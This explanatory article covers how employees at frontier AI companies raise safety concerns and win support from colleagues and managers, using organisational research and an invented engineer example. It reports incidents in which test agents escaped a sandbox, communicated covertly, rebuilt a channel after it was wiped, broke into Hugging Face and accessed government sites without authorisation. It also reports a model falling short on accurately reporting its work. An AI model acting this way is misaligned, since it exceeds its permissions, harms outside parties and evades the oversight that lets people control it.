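# How employees who raise AI safety concerns find support inside their companies

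## What it means to raise a safety concern inside an AI company

Raising a safety concern inside an AI company means telling someone at work that a model, a test or a release could do serious harm, and usually asking for a change. The harm might come from outsiders who misuse a model, for example to break into computer networks, or from a model that acts against its instructions. Such concerns matter most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The engineers and researchers who first notice a danger there can rarely remove it alone, because other people set the release date and control the computing budget.

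Researchers who study organisations use several terms for raising a concern at work. *Voice* means speaking up about a problem or an improvement to someone who could act on it, whether in a remark at a meeting or a long memo. *Issue selling* means trying to get those higher up to give an issue attention and resources, which takes some planning about whom to approach and what evidence to use. *Whistleblowing* means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to stop it. Newspapers mostly use the word for people who go to the press or a regulator, but it also covers reports inside the organisation. A single e-mail to a chief executive about a dangerous test could fit all three definitions.

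An *ally* is a colleague, manager, executive or director who does more than agree with the concern and gives it some time, uses authority to support it or risks their reputation for it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Those colleagues shared his worry, but saying so in a chat took little effort and carried little risk. Employees at several AI companies acted more like allies after the resignation, when they went to their top executives and urged a pause.

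### How a safety concern differs from a report of fraud

A concern about AI safety is often about how likely something is to happen. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and no internal investigation could settle whether that estimate is right. An accountant who reports fraud, by contrast, claims that something has already happened. Records can confirm or refute that claim, and if it is true, the company can hardly argue that the conduct was acceptable.

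Narrower, technical warnings can also look ambiguous when they first appear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a chronology by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that presses for nonprofit oversight of OpenAI, a team at the company noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant. On June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop. Both look like plain errors in hindsight, but at the time a colleague who disagreed would have had little more than a different judgement to offer.

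A dangerous practice may break no law. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI now risks penalties in California if it breaches the framework it published to comply with state law, but many risky choices still break no rule. The reporting policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January includes AI safety among the subjects staff may raise, but it describes only how the company handles possible breaches of law or company policy.

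People who know the subject equally well also disagree about the risks. Companies concede that their risk judgements are partly subjective. Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its capability thresholds now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An employee who raises a safety concern has to win an argument about how much risk is acceptable, whereas one who reports fraud mostly needs others to accept a set of facts. The executive who rejects a safety concern may be honestly mistaken.

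### Who can decide what

Who an employee has to persuade depends on the decision. A research lead usually decides how a team runs its own experiments, including which tools a model gets and how closely anyone watches it. A safety team builds tests and safeguards, and may or may not have the power to stop someone else's work. OpenAI gave its teams some of that power after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

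It can be hard to tell who is in charge of safety at an AI company, even from the inside. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. A former employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025) could never really tell what the company had promised on safety or who was working on it.

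More senior people make decisions about releasing a model. For these decisions, each company has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards for each model the framework covers. The group recommends what to do but cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes every final decision on release, accepts whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, then announced in August that it would revise the framework.

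The board committee has gained authority since the framework came out. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let the committee require safeguards or halt a release. The committee now belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that part-time directors with no visible staff of their own can watch the company closely.

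Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that selects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust need to approve explicitly only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other developers create anyway. Anthropic also collects internal criticism of each draft risk report and sends it with the report, first to these two executives and then to the board and the trust. Ordinary employees' objections can therefore reach the company's leaders in writing, at least on subjects that a risk report covers.

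Google DeepMind discloses less. Under the framework, the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but Google does not name that function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists two internal councils. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King lead the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates projects and advises the teams behind them. Co-founder Shane Legg leads a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. These documents do not make clear whether either council can stop a release.

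All three companies designed these procedures largely for models and their release, and they fit tests on unreleased models less well. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at "Critical", its highest capability level. Google requires its review of the remaining risk for external releases and some high-risk internal uses, but not for further development. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. Where a company has no such rule, the research lead probably decides by default, several levels below anyone named in the framework.

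### Four degrees of success

"Did the company listen?" is too coarse a question, because an employee can get quite far and still leave the danger where it was. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

1. The concern is heard: someone able to act understands it and answers it on its merits.
2. Resources follow: the company puts people, money or computing power into examining or fixing the problem.
3. A decision changes: a test stops, a release moves, a safeguard becomes compulsory.
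4. The danger falls.

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed a warning to top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, according to a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Business Standard (2026), which also ran the article, summarised their concern as poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, which did not address the danger the employees had raised.

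OpenAI's response to the incident is an example of the resources a company can commit to safety. It widened its monitoring, which it estimated would take roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But an attack on another company prompted these measures, and there is no public sign that an argument from staff would have been enough.

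The best recent case of a changed decision is OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company delayed the model on September 28, 2026 over security concerns its own researchers had voiced. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain explained that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. It is hard to judge how much the researchers' warnings contributed, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

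A company may change a decision and still leave the danger in place. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server. The company rebuilt the service, which wiped the agents' message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Within three days of losing the board, the agents had found another way to communicate, and they went on to break into Hugging Face. It is also hard to confirm that a safeguard has worked, because if no accident follows, nobody can be sure there would have been one without it.

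### Why public cases mislead

When an engineer asks for better monitoring and the research lead quickly agrees, no journalist hears about it. Most of what outsiders know about raising concerns comes from attempts that failed or ended in a resignation. Kolter's two requests for a delay are a partial exception, and they became public only because Kolter had to testify in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. The public still has few details about when or why the committee made them.

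Hindsight adds to the distortion. The two employees' e-mails became front-page news after the models had escaped. If the tests had gone smoothly, they would probably have stayed in an inbox, and outsiders can't count how many similar warnings did. The famous cases therefore don't show that warnings usually prove right, or that executives usually ignore them.

Published accounts also tend to come mostly from one side. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI, explained in The Atlantic why the company's culture had become unacceptable. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, in The Indian Express, gives the company's side in one sentence from a spokesperson, who said that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Colleagues who saw the same events differently are mostly still employees, with confidentiality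 agreements and little reason to publish. The slant can also favour the company, since OpenAI chose when and how to announce the Astra delay. Some accounts are also published without full checking. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing Constantin's article.

Public whistleblower cases are good evidence of how a concern can get stuck, but poor evidence of how often that happens. Systematic collections of these cases partly share this weakness.

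### An invented example

The engineer, the company and the events in this example are invented.

An engineer at a frontier AI company maintains the software used to test AI agents on hacking tasks. While fixing an unrelated bug, the engineer finds that the monitoring system, which reads what agents do and raises alarms, covers the agents that staff use every day but not the ones in these tests. Old logs contain files that some agents left where agents on other tasks could read them. As far as anyone knows, nothing has escaped.

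A larger round of tests starts in a week, and the company plans to release the model six weeks after that. The engineer wants to postpone the tests by ten working days to connect the monitors, which would use about a fifth as much computing power as the agents they watch. The research lead who runs the tests thinks the sandbox, the sealed environment around the agents, is enough protection and the files are harmless leftovers. A member of the safety team who is as experienced as the engineer is unsure. No law clearly forbids the tests, and the company's safety framework deals mainly with releases.

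The gap in monitoring and the work needed to close it resemble what OpenAI disclosed about itself in August 2026. The engineer has been heard if the research lead opens the logs and responds to what is in them. Resources might be two colleagues with a free week to connect the monitors, and a changed decision would be a new start date for the tests. The danger falls only if the monitors catch an agent trying to escape and somebody stops it in time.

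## Gaining the support of colleagues

The engineer in the invented example could write to the research lead the same afternoon, but talking to colleagues for a day or two first is probably worth the delay. The larger tests are a week away, and so far the engineer's only evidence is a gap in the monitoring and some old files. If an agent were already trying to get out of the sandbox, writing to the research lead immediately would be the only sensible choice.

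One reason to consult colleagues is that the engineer may be wrong. Another team might already watch the traffic leaving the sandbox, and someone on that team would know. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024), a review of research mostly in health care, cites work on issue selling by middle managers. In that work, managers use a coalition of colleagues partly to check how objective their own opinion is, and partly for suggestions and emotional support.

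Colleagues may also have evidence that the person raising the concern lacks. Someone who knew the test environment better might have understood what the agents' messages at OpenAI meant in May 2026, though outsiders can't tell whether the team that noticed the messages asked anyone. Colleagues can also bring the matter up again later if the research lead says no.

### How a clinic's staff rescued rejected ideas

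*The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, 2021) followed one health-care team for 31 months and tracked 208 ideas that people raised with those who had more power than they did. Those in authority turned down or ignored most of the ideas at first, but the team later carried out 49 of these, just under a quarter of all the ideas tracked. Colleagues had kept them alive until the organisation acted on them, a process the paper calls *voice cultivation*. The 49 ideas took between 41 and 74 weeks from first mention to use.

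People refused ideas for four common reasons. Some thought the idea was unimportant or impossible. Some didn't understand the proposer's work, because nurses, doctors and front-desk staff each saw only part of the clinic. Senior people also resisted ideas that would take away work they regarded as theirs, or give them work they didn't want. The research lead in the invented example has at least two of these reasons to refuse, because the sandbox looks safe enough and the monitors would take time and computing power.

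The three researchers' later article, *How the Best Teams Keep Good Ideas Alive* (Harvard Business Review, 2022), describes how colleagues responded to such refusals. The simplest tactic was to repeat the idea. A nurse swamped by phone calls proposed other ways to handle them, and the doctor thanked her but said the problem couldn't be fixed. Colleagues raised her idea again while she was on maternity leave, and by the time she came back the team was trying out new ways to route calls.

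Other colleagues asked questions until an idea made sense to people from another profession. Some vouched for it by describing a similar experience of their own or naming another institution where it had worked, and some produced a little evidence. A receptionist wanted the staff to have a seat at leadership meetings, but the team leader refused more than once. The receptionist then volunteered to carry messages between the team and the leadership, became indispensable to both, and got the seat.

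The least obvious tactic was to criticise the idea in public. Colleagues who named a specific weakness gave supporters a problem to solve. The researchers found that the best way to stop an idea was to raise no specific objection, because its supporters then had nothing to answer. So a research lead who tells an engineer "the monitors will slow every run by a third" is more useful than one who says "interesting, let's keep it in mind".

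Which tactic works depends on why an idea was refused. Harvard Business Review warns against repeating an idea that the people in charge think is unimportant or impossible, and says that vouching for it works better. When an idea would shift work from one person to another, the clinic's staff had more success if they worked out the details with both people. Some stalled ideas revived only after a new, related shock, much as OpenAI widened its monitoring only after the Hugging Face break-in.

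A clinic may not resemble an AI company closely. The researchers also watched only one team and ran no experiment, so the ideas that colleagues took up may have been better, or easier to carry out, from the start. Time is a larger problem, because even the quickest of the 49 ideas took 41 weeks, and the engineer has one week before the tests and seven before the release. This kind of cultivation looks more promising for establishing a standing rule, such as requiring monitors for every agent test, than for stopping next Monday's run. The engineer can still use the same tactics to try to stop the run, but they would have to work much faster.

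### Repeating a colleague's point

Bain, Kreps and colleagues (2021) tested one of these tactics, *amplification*, on its own in experiments. Their paper, *Amplifying Voice in Organizations*, defines it as publicly endorsing another person's contribution and giving that person the credit. Roddel (2021) describes the experiments in *Peers who boost marginalized voices help others, and themselves, study shows*.

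In one experiment, 1,188 people read the transcript of a sales meeting at a fictional insurance company. Two employees each offered an idea, and a third ignored both. Depending on the version, the first employee then endorsed the second one's idea, offered another idea, or stayed quiet. Readers rated both employees' status higher when the first had endorsed the second one's idea. Another 1,501 people listened to a similar meeting, with the speakers' gender and rank also varied. In an added version, the first employee promoted their own earlier idea. Endorsing a colleague still raised the speaker's status the most.

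The researchers then collected data from 77 employees of a nonprofit that serves people with developmental disabilities. The director picked out 22 who seemed to have less influence than they should, and the researchers trained them to amplify others. Two weeks later, their status had risen, while the untrained staff's had not changed. This result is weaker than it sounds because the director chose the 22 for their low influence, and some might have gained status anyway.

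Amplification helped people who pointed out problems, as employees with safety concerns do, as much as people who suggested improvements. It also helped the person doing the amplifying, so a colleague who backs the engineer in a meeting is not necessarily making a sacrifice. But nobody in the fictional meeting risked having a release delayed. Bain and colleagues measured status and the perceived quality of ideas, and higher status for the engineer would not by itself get any monitors connected.

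People rated the same idea more highly when someone had endorsed it, so amplification can help a mistaken concern as easily as a sound one. Colleagues should check the logs before repeating what the engineer found in them.

### Why colleagues hold back

People often keep quiet when a colleague raises a concern, even if backing the colleague would be easy and good for their own standing. This is partly because a concern about a test also reflects on everyone who went along with the test, whether or not the speaker means it to.

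*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people react to someone who refuses on principle to comply. In one, participants gave a speech that went against their own views, then disliked a person they learned had refused on principle to do so. People who had not been asked to give the speech preferred the refuser to someone who had obeyed.

Another of the studies, recounted in the later paper *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), used a police line-up. The task was to pick a burglary suspect from a set in which the obvious culprit was the only African American. Participants judged a previous participant who had refused to choose and had called the task offensive. Those who only observed liked the refuser better than a participant who had accused the Black suspect. Those who had already made the accusation themselves disliked the refuser. They expected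 the refuser to look down on them, and this expectation accounted for the dislike. The dislike was weaker among participants who first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

Equally decent people can therefore react in opposite ways to the same concern, depending on what they have already done. A researcher who has run unmonitored tests for six months is like the participants who had picked a suspect, while a security engineer who had no part in the tests is more like an observer. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the researcher cares less about safety.

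An objector's rank also affects how colleagues respond. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that earlier findings conflicted on how people treat moral objectors, with some suggesting that objections could reaffirm shared values and win approval. In their own three experiments, people saw objectors with little formal power as less warm and penalised them more. A junior engineer may therefore be penalised more than a senior one for raising the same concern.

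*Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013) studied a harsher situation, in which people report members of their own group. In the experiment, 192 students played a game in groups of two or three. In each round, every student drew a random number of points and then stated a figure. The game paid out the stated figure, so lying was profitable. Group members could see what the others had drawn and stated, and any of them could report the group to a central authority. If anyone did, every member who had overstated their points paid a penalty of three times the excess. Whoever made the report gained no money from it.

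After the third and sixth of nine rounds, one randomly chosen member left each group of three. In one version of the game, that person then joined a group at random. In the other, both remaining members of a group had to accept the newcomer. Before voting, they learned whether the newcomer had reported anyone, whether the newcomer had paid a penalty and how much the newcomer had claimed on average.

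When students were assigned to groups at random, enough of them reported liars to make lying largely unprofitable. When groups voted on whom to admit, they generally shunned students who had reported someone, even if nobody in the group lied. Liars had a better chance of getting into at least some groups. Reporting became rarer and lying more common. Reuben and Stephenson had anticipated that honest people might reject a reporter because they, too, could one day be tempted to lie.

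Asking a colleague to look at some logs is much milder than reporting a group to an authority that fines it, so the game is more relevant to an engineer who goes over the research team's heads without telling them first. It suggests that, where time allows, the engineer should tell the people who run the tests about the gap before they hear about it from someone with the power to stop them.

### What AI staff told interviewers

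Colleagues may also stay quiet because most of them privately share a concern but wrongly think that few others do, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A small amount of evidence suggests that this happens in AI companies.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied the "license to critique", or how free people feel to raise ethical objections in their team. They recruited 16 people from three teams at two multinational companies and from one activist group. Each team spent 90 minutes on a card game in which players imagine how an AI product could go wrong. All but one of the players then gave an individual interview about how the game differed from discussions at work.

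One researcher had long avoided some subjects, such as AI displacing workers, with certain teammates because she assumed they weren't interested. After hearing them speculate during the game, she realized she could easily have misjudged them. A participant at the other company thought afterward that her team mostly agreed and that she now knew who her allies were. In another session, a man told his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it to them before, though they worked on physical systems together and often discussed safety.

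Ordinary work gave participants few openings to raise concerns. One described large company meetings where someone presents a new technology and the chat fills up with thumbs-up symbols and praise, which makes it hard to speak against it. Some held back when a manager was present, though members of one team that played the game with its own manager reported that they spoke freely. Others had been told they were too negative. Teams also ruled subjects "out of scope", which let them drop a concern politely without calling it wrong.

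One participant in the game noticed that people became defensive and stopped imagining what could go wrong as soon as a discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change a product directly but may help people find allies.

Colleagues who agree with a concern don't always help address it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. It calls these workers *ethics entrepreneurs* because they had no authority to require anything and had to promote ethics through persuasion and personal contacts. They found product teams generally agreeable. One recalled that everyone was happy to take part at first, but as the launch date approached, the same teams had no time. Another explained that nobody was hostile,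 but the teams were under pressure to release the product.

Some workers got around this by studying the team first. One trust and safety worker would ask whether a particular person on a product team tended to have a lot of influence. The worker would then decide who needed to be at the meeting, together with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the group. Teams were also more open to advice at the design stage than just before launch, when acting on a major suggestion meant a delay.

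Companies reorganised their teams so often that a worker could suddenly lose contact with a product manager they had spent a long time winning over. One intern had three bosses in three months. The ethics teams may also have been less visible than their members thought. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their own firm. Of the six who replied, only one had.

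Both sets of interviews took place before the agents and release rules of 2026, and they dealt largely with fairness, privacy and similar harms. Neither sample can show how common these experiences were, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Employees still face pressure from launch dates, as the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring found.

### Whom to ask, and how

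The line-up experiment suggests starting with someone who knows the subject but had no part in the decision. For the engineer, that might be a security specialist from another team or the member of the safety team who is still unsure. An undecided expert is a better first reader than a friend who already agrees, because the friend will probably miss what the engineer missed.

The engineer should next talk to someone who works closely with the tests, because only those people know what a delay of ten working days would disrupt. They are also the most likely to resent the objection. If people dislike objectors because they expect to be looked down on, it should help to show that the engineer doesn't blame them. The engineer maintains the test software and can truthfully say, "I've been working on this for a year and I missed it too." The experiments did not test that sentence, but the idea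 follows fairly directly from their findings about self-respect.

Finding a colleague with formal standing early on also helps, because people are much less tolerant of objectors who lack it. This colleague need not be a manager. A respected engineer whom the research lead usually consults may help more than someone with a more senior title in another department.

To invite disagreement, the engineer should ask a question that a colleague can investigate, such as "What harmless process could have left these files, and how would we check?" Asking "Do you think this is a problem?" mostly produces a polite yes. It helps to decide beforehand what would settle the matter. If the files turn out to come from a clean-up script, the engineer should drop that part of the argument and tell everyone who has heard it. Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues cite research that found that nurses on hospital wards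 managed errors better when they took weak signals seriously, questioned their own assumptions and deferred to whoever knew the problem best, including people of lower rank.

These early conversations mostly belong in private, where a colleague can ask a basic question or change their mind without an audience. In an open message channel, the people who approved the tests may read the first post as an accusation, and a row of celebratory emoji under a launch announcement can make doubters think they are alone. But in a private conversation, nobody else can correct a mistake, and two worried people can easily make each other more worried.

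An open channel is better once colleagues have checked the facts and the research lead needs to see that several people share the concern. It is also right when other teams need the information immediately, for instance because their agents use the same server. Before anyone posts, the supporters should agree on what they are asking for. *From an Uncoordinated Cacophony to a Coordinated Harmony* (2025), a theoretical paper on collective voice, distinguishes coordinated voice from many individual voices added together. If one colleague asks for a delay, another for a better sandbox and a third for the test to be cancelled, the research lead can refuse each request separately.

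An employee who has been worrying alone can easily mistake sympathy for support. They can find out what a colleague will do by asking for something small by a set date, such as half an hour with the logs by Wednesday, a trial connection of one monitor, or a sentence of backing at Thursday's planning meeting. Some will decline. Ethics workers told Ali et al. that speaking up was risky, often most of all for people from marginalised backgrounds, so a colleague who won't speak in the meeting may have good reasons and may still be willing to check the numbers.

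A colleague who spends the half-hour reviewing the file and is still unconvinced helps more than one who sends a kind message but never opens it. If the safety team member finds that the sandbox blocks the route the engineer was worried about, the engineer may be able to request three days instead of ten. If the member finds a fourth set of files that nobody had noticed, the engineer has new evidence and a second person who can explain it to the research lead.

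## Persuading a manager or executive

By midweek, the engineer in the invented example may have checked the concern more thoroughly and found a colleague who will back it, but neither the engineer nor the colleague can move the test date. The research lead and a few people higher up can, so the engineer needs one of them as an ally. Researchers have studied when reporting wrongdoing stops it, and how people in the middle of a hierarchy get those at the top to take up an issue.

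### When a report gets results

In *Organizational Dissidence*, Janet Near and Marcia Miceli used theories of power and motivation to explain how an organisation's authorities react when an employee reports wrongdoing. Their *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995) defines a report as effective if the reported practice stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report, so a sympathetic reply doesn't count, nor does a review that finishes after the release.

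In their model, a report is more likely to succeed if the person making it is credible and has some power, which is one reason anonymous reports are at a disadvantage. It also helps if the recipient is powerful and supportive, and if whoever is responsible for the reported practice has little power to defend it. Convincing evidence improves the odds, especially evidence of something clearly illegal. An organisation that depends on the practice will resist giving it up.

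The engineer maintains the test software and so is credible on the subject, but has little power. The research lead has the authority to postpone the tests, but the plan in question is the lead's own. The logs prove that the monitors miss the test agents, but not that any agent is dangerous. No law clearly forbids the tests.

The company depends on the test results to release the model in seven weeks, which looks like the biggest obstacle, but it has no particular need to run the tests unmonitored. If the engineer can show that monitored tests would still finish before the release, the research lead has much less to lose by agreeing to the monitoring.

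The model is more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict the outcome. In 1995 Near and Miceli described research on what makes whistleblowers effective as "woefully absent". CPA Academy's *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors* cites a later review of accounting research that grouped the influences on whistleblowing in much the same way: the whistleblower, the recipient, the wrongdoer, the organisation, and a fifth group combining the organisation's dependence on the wrongdoing with the credibility of the evidence. The similarity between these lists does not show which factor matters most. The model also assumes that there is wrongdoing to stop, whereas the engineer and the research lead disagree about a risk.

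### How managers judge the person who objects

A manager who hears an objection also forms an opinion of the person who raised it. Management researcher Ethan Burris studied this in a 2012 article comparing *challenging voice*, which tries to change accepted practices, with *supportive voice*, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the article's three studies.

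The first study covered 281 restaurant managers and the supervisors above them. Managers who tended to challenge existing practices were more likely to get poor performance ratings, while those who tended to support the practices got better ones. This could be because troublesome employees challenge more, so Burris also ran experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookshop chain's new music department. Team leaders again gave challengers lower ratings and less support.

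The experiments suggest that the challenge itself lowers a manager's opinion of the challenger. But the student leaders had no lasting relationship with the challengers and would not face the consequences of ignoring them. A research lead who has worked with the engineer for a year has more information to judge the engineer by.

Managers who doubt their ability may react worse than others to employees who speak up. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) reports a field study at a multinational oil and gas company, where managers with less confidence in their ability to manage asked for less input and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers lowered some participants' confidence as managers. These participants were less open to an employee's input, and defensiveness about their competence helped to explain why.

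The engineer can't know whether the research lead feels insecure, and it would be unwise to guess aloud. But it is easy to raise the matter in private first and present the gap as one that became visible only when the engineer fixed another bug. The research lead can then agree without admitting to a mistake in front of the team.

Challenging a manager doesn't always damage the employee's standing. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* studied 7,578 employees and their 335 general managers at a national restaurant chain. Employees did well when they and their manager agreed that they spoke up a lot. This is only a correlation, and perhaps good managers both notice employees who speak up and treat them well.

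A friendly relationship with the manager may help less than employees expect. MacMillan et al. (2020) studied 55 leaders and 214 employees and found that leaders took more interest in warnings about threats when the warnings came from high-ranking staff they were not close to. Hurst, one of the researchers, said in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* that the team had expected leaders to be more receptive to people they felt close to, but they weren't. If the engineer can bring only one supporter, a senior security specialist whom the research lead barely knows may be a better choice than the research lead's friend.

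### Which superior to approach

In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) examined whom employees have in mind when they decide whether to speak up. They interviewed 89 people at a high-tech multinational, choosing two manufacturing units and two research and development units because their scores on a company survey about speaking up were very different. Employees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their direct boss.

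Interviewees explaining why they kept quiet with a direct boss cited futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, usually because they thought the boss could not act. With more senior leaders, they cited fear more often than futility, and those who did expect to fail thought the leader would not be interested. Much of the fear was closer to automatic deference to rank than a response to anything the leader had done. The 1.8 ratio compares the reasons people gave in interviews, so it doesn't measure how often managers are actually powerless or vindictive.

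The leaders who mattered most also differed between units. They were plant directors in manufacturing and division heads in research and development. Detert and Treviño suggest that a unit's climate for speaking up depends mainly on whoever can resolve its most important uncertainties. At an AI company, that person might be the executive who allocates computing power, even if someone else has "safety" in their title.

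Burris et al. (2022) later found that the recipient's rank and competence also affect what speaking up achieves. According to a summary of *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, speaking up to leaders who are receptive and able to act helps a unit. When nobody acts, it can hurt the unit and make speaking up harder next time.

The engineer should first find out whether the research lead is free to move the tests. If the lead says "I'd give you the ten days, but the release date isn't mine," the next person to approach is whoever sets that date, and the lead may be willing to come along. If the lead could postpone the tests but doesn't want to, the engineer needs either better evidence or a decision from someone higher up, and should tell the lead before seeking that decision.

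### Packaging, timing and involving others

In a 2001 study, Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and two colleagues asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe their successful and failed attempts to win top management's attention for an issue. From the 82 accounts they collected, they identified three kinds of moves, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes.

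*Packaging* moves are ways of presenting an issue, such as setting it out like a business plan or connecting it to a goal the organisation already has. The engineer might connect the missing monitors to the reliability of the test results, since an agent that can read another agent's files may not have solved a task by itself. It is harder to choose whether to lead with a moral reason or a financial one.

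*Involvement* moves bring in colleagues and superiors, formally or informally. *Process* moves include preparing thoroughly, using the organisation's usual channels, and judging when to press and when to wait. The managers relied on knowing who influenced whom, what their organisation considered appropriate and what it was trying to achieve. An engineer who joined last month may know none of this, which is another reason to talk to colleagues first.

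MIT Sloan Management Review cautions that this evidence comes from one hospital and relies on managers' memories. Managers may also credit a success to their own skill when the executives would have agreed anyway. Their accounts can suggest tactics but can't show how much each one helps.

In the University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, Ashford and James Detert draw on similar research to recommend tailoring the argument to the listener, controlling anger, involving others, proposing specific fixes, and using the kinds of data the company's leaders prefer. At a frontier AI company, a short log showing two agents using the same file will probably persuade a research lead better than an essay about catastrophic risk.

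Two of their steps suit safety concerns less well. One is to present an issue as an opportunity instead of a response to a threat. The engineer can honestly say that monitoring would make the tests more informative, but the main reason for the delay is that an agent might escape. If the engineer plays down this risk in the memo and emphasizes the benefits, the research lead may treat the monitors as an optional improvement and schedule them for next quarter.

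They also advise waiting for the right moment. That makes sense for a new policy, but the engineer can influence these tests only before they start. The best moment is probably before the research lead tells other teams the schedule, because a change after that is more embarrassing and disrupts more people's work. If an agent appears to be escaping, the engineer should raise it immediately.

Employees watch for signs that leaders will listen. In the 1990s, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what made conditions favourable for raising an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Leaders who seem impatient may therefore hear fewer warnings, even if they have never rejected one.

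Early attempts can also make later ones easier. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed employees of a high-tech manufacturer for six years as they tried to get environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group gradually built up assets, learned from earlier attempts and changed its tactics. A refusal this week would still matter because the tests would go ahead, but the engineer could use the same measurements and contacts in the next argument about monitoring.

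### When to bring a solution

Employees often hear that they should bring solutions as well as problems. Nieberle and Fladerer (2025), in *Voice Echoes*, a review of research on what happens after employees speak up, give this advice qualified support. They distinguish *promotive* voice, which suggests an improvement, from *prohibitive* voice, which warns of harm. A warning is riskier for the speaker because the listener can become defensive and miss the good intention behind it. Nieberle and Fladerer recommend pairing a warning with a reasonable suggestion.

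A workable proposal also makes it easier for a manager to say yes. *Selling Issues with Solutions* (Alt and Craig, 2016) cites earlier research in which many attempts to promote social issues inside companies failed because nobody had a viable solution. A research lead who is told "We need to take agent safety more seriously" still has to work out what to do, and a busy one probably won't. The employee could instead propose something the lead can approve, such as connecting the existing monitors to the agents, which would take ten working days.

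A proposal helps most when the speaker understands the cause of the problem and knows roughly what the fix will require. The engineer knows both, because monitors already cover the agents that staff use every day. If the speaker doesn't understand the proposal well, it can do harm, because the discussion moves to its flaws. If the research lead shows that the monitors would break half the tests, people may leave the meeting thinking the danger has gone away too.

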